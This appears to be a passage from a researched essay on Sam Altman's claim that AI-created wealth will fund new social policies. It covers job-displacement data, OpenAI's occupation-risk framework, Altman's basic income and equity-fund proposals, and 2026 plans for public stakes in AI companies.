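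The US labour market as a whole shows little sign of upheaval. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that has tracked the job market since ChatGPT's release, looks at whether workers are changing occupations unusually fast and whether unemployed people are taking longer to find work. It found no meaningful change for workers in jobs highly exposed to AI up to March 2026, according to The Next Web. This is good evidence against a jobs apocalypse but much weaker evidence against Altman's sentence, because one occupation can shrink quickly without much effect on the overall mix. The 130,180 jobs lost in customer service, for example, are less than 0.1% of US employment.

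### OpenAI's map of 921 occupations

In April 2026 OpenAI published *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), its own attempt to identify the jobs most at risk. The framework sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million US jobs, into four groups. It starts with exposure, the share of an occupation's working time spent on tasks AI could affect, but Richmond argues that exposure is "too blunt" to predict displacement by itself. For example, court reporters are among the most exposed workers on some measures, but in most of the United States the law requires a human to certify each transcript.

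Richmond therefore adds two questions, which are close to the distinctions Altman drew at the Federal Reserve. The first is whether the work needs a person, for physical, legal or personal reasons. The second is how much more of the work people will buy if AI makes it cheaper. Economists measure the second with elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price.

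Suppose 100 workers produce 100 reports a week, and AI lets each produce 10% more. If the price falls by 10% and the price elasticity of demand is −1.5, customers want 115 reports, and the firm needs about 105 workers. If the elasticity is −0.5, customers want only 105 reports, and the firm needs about 95 workers. AI is equally capable in both cases, but employment rises in the first and falls in the second.

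| Group | Share of US jobs | Working time AI could affect | Working time where ChatGPT use already appears | Unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% to 3.2% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% to 5.1% |

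OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists data-entry clerks, telemarketers and proofreaders among the workers whose jobs could be at higher risk of automation. Lawyers, accountants and software developers would mostly see their work reorganised, though Richmond warns that employment in this group may also fall. Tutors and financial advisers could become more numerous, while plumbers and roofers should see little change for now. The highest-risk group contains about 27 million jobs, but OpenAI stresses that it isn't predicting they will all disappear.

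The gap between the third and fourth columns suggests another reason why Altman's fears had not come true by May 2026. Even in the jobs most at risk, people used ChatGPT for only about a quarter of the working time it could affect. Slow adoption would explain the absence of the job losses he feared at least as well as the idea that part of the work needs a human. It is also a less reassuring explanation, because adoption can still rise.

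The method has weaknesses, some of which Richmond acknowledges. OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.4, judged which occupations need a person and estimated how demand would respond to lower prices, and Richmond calls the demand figures the least directly observed part of the framework. The usage data come from consumers' ChatGPT conversations in the second half of 2025, so they would probably miss an AI system a company had installed to answer its phones. Richmond treats the heavy use of ChatGPT in high-risk jobs as support for the categories, but use is almost as heavy in the jobs that could grow, so it doesn't help predict whether a job will shrink or grow.

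The unemployment figures don't show AI pushing people out of exposed jobs either, since the rate rose most in the group with the least exposure. However, Richmond groups unemployed people by their last occupation, so this comparison leaves out graduates who have never had a job. They are among the people Altman had expected AI to hurt first.

Richmond is also more cautious about customer service than Altman was. Richmond writes that AI may already be able to do almost everything an online representative does, but that many people still prefer to speak to a human, and that the framework's strict definition of jobs that need a person doesn't include that preference. If the preference proves strong, some of these jobs could last well after AI can do them.

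All of this concerns the next few years. Richmond accepts that automation could eventually make some kinds of work so cheap and abundant that no increase in demand would save the jobs. That is close to the future Altman describes in the essay, where machine intelligence costs little more than electricity, so we can't use the 18% figure to estimate how many jobs would go if he is right.

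## Whether new wealth makes new policies possible

Altman's sentence moves from lost jobs to a richer world without explaining how cheap machines would pay for new policies. His essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) had explained this four years earlier. It argued that labour is the main cost at many stages of production, so cheap machine labour would make most things cheaper. If robots build a house on your land using solar power and materials dug up on site, the house costs little more than hiring the robots. If other robots built those robots, hiring them is cheap too. Society can then produce and buy far more with what it has, which is what Altman means by wealth.

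He gave a second example in a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*. An answer that used to take an hour of a $1,000-an-hour lawyer's time might cost a few cents of electricity. The lawyer loses $1,000, the client saves nearly all of it, and people who could never have afforded the lawyer also get answers. The winners could repay the lawyer in full and still be better off, but the technology doesn't make them do so. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, said at a seminar with Altman that society would ideally compensate people for the costs of adjusting to new technology, "though we normally don't". GovAI published the seminar as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022).

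In 2021 Altman warned that if policy didn't adapt, "most people will end up worse off than they are today". *The Gentle Singularity* contains no such warning.

### The policies he used to price

Altman had been considering some of the new policies since 2014, though he describes them as ones "we never could" seriously entertain before. In a post on inequality that year, he suggested a basic income of $15,000 a year for any adult who wanted it. He put the cost at about $3.5 trillion, a little over 20% of GDP. Scrapping existing benefits might save 10% of GDP, and phasing out the payment for higher earners would save more. He thought the numbers "sort of" made sense. However, anyone whose current benefits exceed $15,000 would lose money. Altman dwelt mostly on non-financial obstacles. He wrote that many people dislike giving money away, and that a basic income might do little about the feeling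 of inequality.

In 2016 Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and in a post for the firm, *Basic Income*, he offered to fund a five-year study of whether people with a guaranteed income would "sit around and play video games" or create new things. *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (2016), a follow-up he wrote with two colleagues, announced a pilot in Oakland, California. It also contains an early version of the 2025 sentence. The three wrote that basic income looked "fiscally challenging today", but that by the time technology had replaced enough jobs to make it necessary, the same technology should have produced the resources to pay for it. They gave no reason why the resources should arrive by the time they were needed.

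A year later, Altman proposed in *American Equity* to give every adult citizen a share of GDP. The payments would start at a few hundred dollars a year and rise to between 10 and 20% of GDP once GDP per head had doubled, which takes 35 years at 2% growth a year.

Altman's most detailed plan was the American Equity Fund, in *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would give the fund new shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it cash worth 2.5% of their land's value. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to all citizens over 18. Altman started from $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double in ten years, and subtracted 15% because the tax would make them less attractive to own.

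| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15% fall | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Tax at 2.5% | $2.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult, for 250 million adults | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

Altman rounded the result to $13,500. More than half of it would arrive as shares, which people would have to sell to pay rent. The total also includes tax from every company, although he meant to exempt those below a certain size, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.

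Altman's projection does not depend on an AI boom. He assumed that company values would double, based on the average growth of the past century, and that land values would grow only slightly faster than usual. Without any growth, the same tax would have paid about $6,800 per adult in 2021. That is too little to live on, but it contradicts the claim that the country was too poor to consider such a policy.

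Gale told the seminar that he loved "the spirit" of the plan and the idea of making everybody an owner, but he worried about collecting the money. If a government taxes companies and land, people move their wealth into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that yachts don't grow in value, so he was content to leave them untaxed and focus on the assets that would produce great fortunes. A company also has a share price, which makes it easier to value than a person's whole estate. Companies might still move abroad, but Gale worried about this less than Altman did, because the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income. Neither thought a lack of money made the plan impossible.

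### How quick is "so quickly"?

The 2021 plan also offers a way to measure the speed that Altman's sentence leaves vague. He wanted small payments to begin soon, but the full 2.5% rate would apply only once GDP had risen 50% from the day the law passed. That would take about 20 years at 2% annual growth, about 14 at 3%, and about four at 10%, the rate in the scenario Amodei described to Axios. The US economy grew 2.8% after inflation in 2024, the last full year before the essay appeared. At that pace, someone who lost a job at 45 when the law passed would be about 60 when the full payments began.

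Altman noted that the previous 50% rise, up to 2019, had taken 13 years. This is right only if price rises count as growth. After inflation, the economy grew by about a quarter over that period. On his measure, 2% inflation could trigger the full tax after 20 years without anyone becoming richer. If prices fell, the economy might never reach his trigger, however much it produced. Altman now thinks falling prices are possible. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told a conference in March 2026 that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world". A law of this kind would have to measure output after adjusting for prices, but the 2021 essay doesn't include this requirement.

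The economist Robin Hanson also questioned the evidence for fast growth. He asked why scientists' wages aren't two or three times higher if, as the essay reports, they are two or three times as productive as before. Mowshowitz, who quotes the exchange, answered with help from OpenAI's o3-pro model that pay takes years to follow productivity, because contracts are slow to change and employers keep part of the gain. He guessed at a rise of about 10%. This is a reasonable defence of the scientists' claim, since universities don't pay by the discovery. But if workers can wait years for a share of the gains when AI makes them more productive, those it replaces can't count on getting any through the market.

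### Who would have to agree

Yglesias (2025), in *A Rawlsian case for smallness*, called the essay "excessively breezy" about the policy challenges. By 2021 Altman had published a plan with a tax rate, a list of what to tax and a payout, and had predicted that politicians who backed it early would become "enormously popular". That record fits poorly with Mowshowitz's defence that naming painful trade-offs too early only invites attack. Altman may have lost confidence in the plan since. At the seminar with Gale he called his economic and policy predictions "probably bad".

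Altman has argued that growth makes redistribution easier. In an economy that isn't growing, he wrote in 2021, people try to "vote money away from each other", because one person's gain is another's loss. With fast growth, a government can give more to some people while everyone else still gets richer. This is a good reason to expect wealth to widen the choice of policies, but his historical example supports a different conclusion. He noted that Franklin Roosevelt created a safety net in the Great Depression that nobody would have thought possible five years earlier. The American economy had shrunk by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, so hardship made the new policy possible in that case.

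Klein's deeper objection was that AI would make the owners of companies and land more powerful, while Altman's plan required the government to tax those same owners much more heavily. Altman replied that giving people shares also gives them some power over time. Klein answered that power would have to shift before anyone could pass the plan, and Altman conceded that this was "deeply out of my area of expertise". He suggested settling the terms before the money arrives, as OpenAI had done by capping its investors' profits, and said of the cap, "The ink is dry on that." OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, so an early agreement evidently doesn't help much if the company can later rewrite it.

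Mowshowitz takes the objection further, doubting that anyone could enforce a social contract in a world with superintelligence. He expects a very rich society to treat its poorer members rather well, but thinks "nothing will be forcing the elite to do so".

People who lose power at work may keep it elsewhere. Retired people can't strike, but they receive large public pensions, partly because they vote. The objection therefore depends on how likely voters are to lose control of the machines or their owners, a possibility Mowshowitz takes seriously. In his 2021 plan, Altman proposed limiting voters' power through a constitutional amendment restricting the range of the tax, to stop people "consistently voting themselves more money" and stifling growth.

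Altman sounded closer to his critics four months before *The Gentle Singularity*, when he wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need "early intervention". In the June essay, he expects the social contract to change gradually over decades. The February post also floated a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. This would help people with something to build, but it would do less for a laid-off support agent. If machine intelligence ends up costing little more than electricity, the value of a free supply wouldn't cover much of the agent's rent. Altman wrote in the same post that land might become dramatically more expensive. A compute budget wouldn't address that, whereas his 2021 plan included a tax on land.

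### From a yearly tax to a 5% stake

In March 2026, at the conference where he talked about falling prices, Altman said that capitalism had always depended on some balance between labour and capital, and that this changes if people can't outwork a computer chip. He reasoned that if there were an easy answer everyone accepted, it would already be in place, and said, "I don't think anyone knows what to do". He expected the next few years to bring "a painful adjustment".

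Less than four weeks later, Altman's company, OpenAI, published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper of suggestions. The paper calls them "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to develop them. According to Lichtenberg's *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (2026), the paper proposes moving taxes from wages towards company profits and capital gains, and perhaps taxing automated labour. It also proposes a public wealth fund that AI companies would help finance, with the returns going to citizens.

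The argument for the tax change is that taxes on wages pay for much of the American safety net, so if income moves from wages to profits, a country can grow richer while its government has less to spend on people who lose their jobs. This corrects the 2025 sentence, because new wealth would then pay for new policy only after the government had changed what it taxes. Altman named a rate for such a tax in 2021, but Lichtenberg points out that the 2026 paper gives no rate for corporate tax. In the passage that Angelo (2026) quotes in Fortune, the only suggestion is that policymakers "could rebalance the tax base".

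The paper improves on the older plan in one respect, by calling for benefits that expand automatically when job losses from AI pass a set threshold. The full American Equity Fund would not have taken effect until the country became richer, however many people had already lost their work. The new trigger would cover people even if AI replaces workers before it creates much wealth. But somebody would have to decide which job losses AI had caused, which is hard, as the figures for customer service show.

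Critics mostly attacked the motive behind the paper. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called it "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, hoped that OpenAI would now stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, objected to the redistribution itself on libertarian grounds but praised the paper's proposals for deregulation.

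By July the wealth fund had become a possible deal. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company and hoped other AI companies would do the same, but described the talks as very preliminary. The Next Web (2026) valued the stake at $42.6 billion, based on a price of $852 billion for the whole company. Silicon Canals calculated that this comes to a one-time $320 per American household, in shares that most people couldn't sell. Under the 2021 plan, every large company, including OpenAI, would have handed over 5% of itself every two years.

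Reports differ on when Altman first took the idea to the Trump administration. The Next Web dates it to early 2026, but Tom's Hardware, citing CNBC, puts it in early 2025. If the earlier date is right, he already had a particular policy in mind when he wrote *The Gentle Singularity* but left it out of the essay.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax payable in shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The public would get votes and board seats as well as dividends. According to Tom's Hardware, Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and estimated that it could pay each American $1,000 a year. The fund would have to pay out about 5% of its value every year, but some of these companies make no profit. OpenAI's documents projected a loss of $14 billion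 for 2026. Until the unprofitable companies start making money, the fund could pay the dividend only from the profitable ones or by selling shares.

Both plans also depend on AI companies keeping the gains from AI. If competition pushes the price of machine intelligence down to the cost of electricity, as Altman expects, much of the gain will go to landowners and to the businesses and customers who use AI. People could then lose their jobs to AI and receive little from their shares in AI companies. The 2021 fund would have been safer because its money would have come from taxes on land and on large companies in every industry.

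*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post, argues that dividends on 5% of one industry can't replace wages on any scale, and that a government with a financial interest in AI companies may be slower to regulate them. The first point is plainly right at $320 a household. The second is less certain because, as the post mentions, governments tax cigarettes and still restrict them. The post also compares the idea to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a dividend from oil. Alaska is the best precedent for Altman's sentence, since sudden wealth there did lead to a new policy. But the state already owned the land under its largest oilfield, so it avoided the difficulty Klein raised of having to take the money from someone.

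Nearly all these schemes pay everyone the same, whether or not they have lost anything to AI. That makes the schemes simpler to run and probably more popular, but it spreads the money thinly by including people who have lost nothing. Axios reports that Anthropic has suggested investment accounts for all citizens that would give priority to people in jobs exposed to AI, which is closer to compensating people for their losses.

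President Trump said in June 2026 that a public stake in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing". His administration had taken 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 with money from an existing chip-subsidy law, but Axios wrote that a deal with the AI companies would probably need an act of Congress. In late August, IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) described the Sanders bill as still a proposal and reported a warning from Congress's research service that companies or shareholders could challenge it on constitutional grounds. No federal basic income, equity fund or public stake in an AI lab appears to have become law by December 2026.
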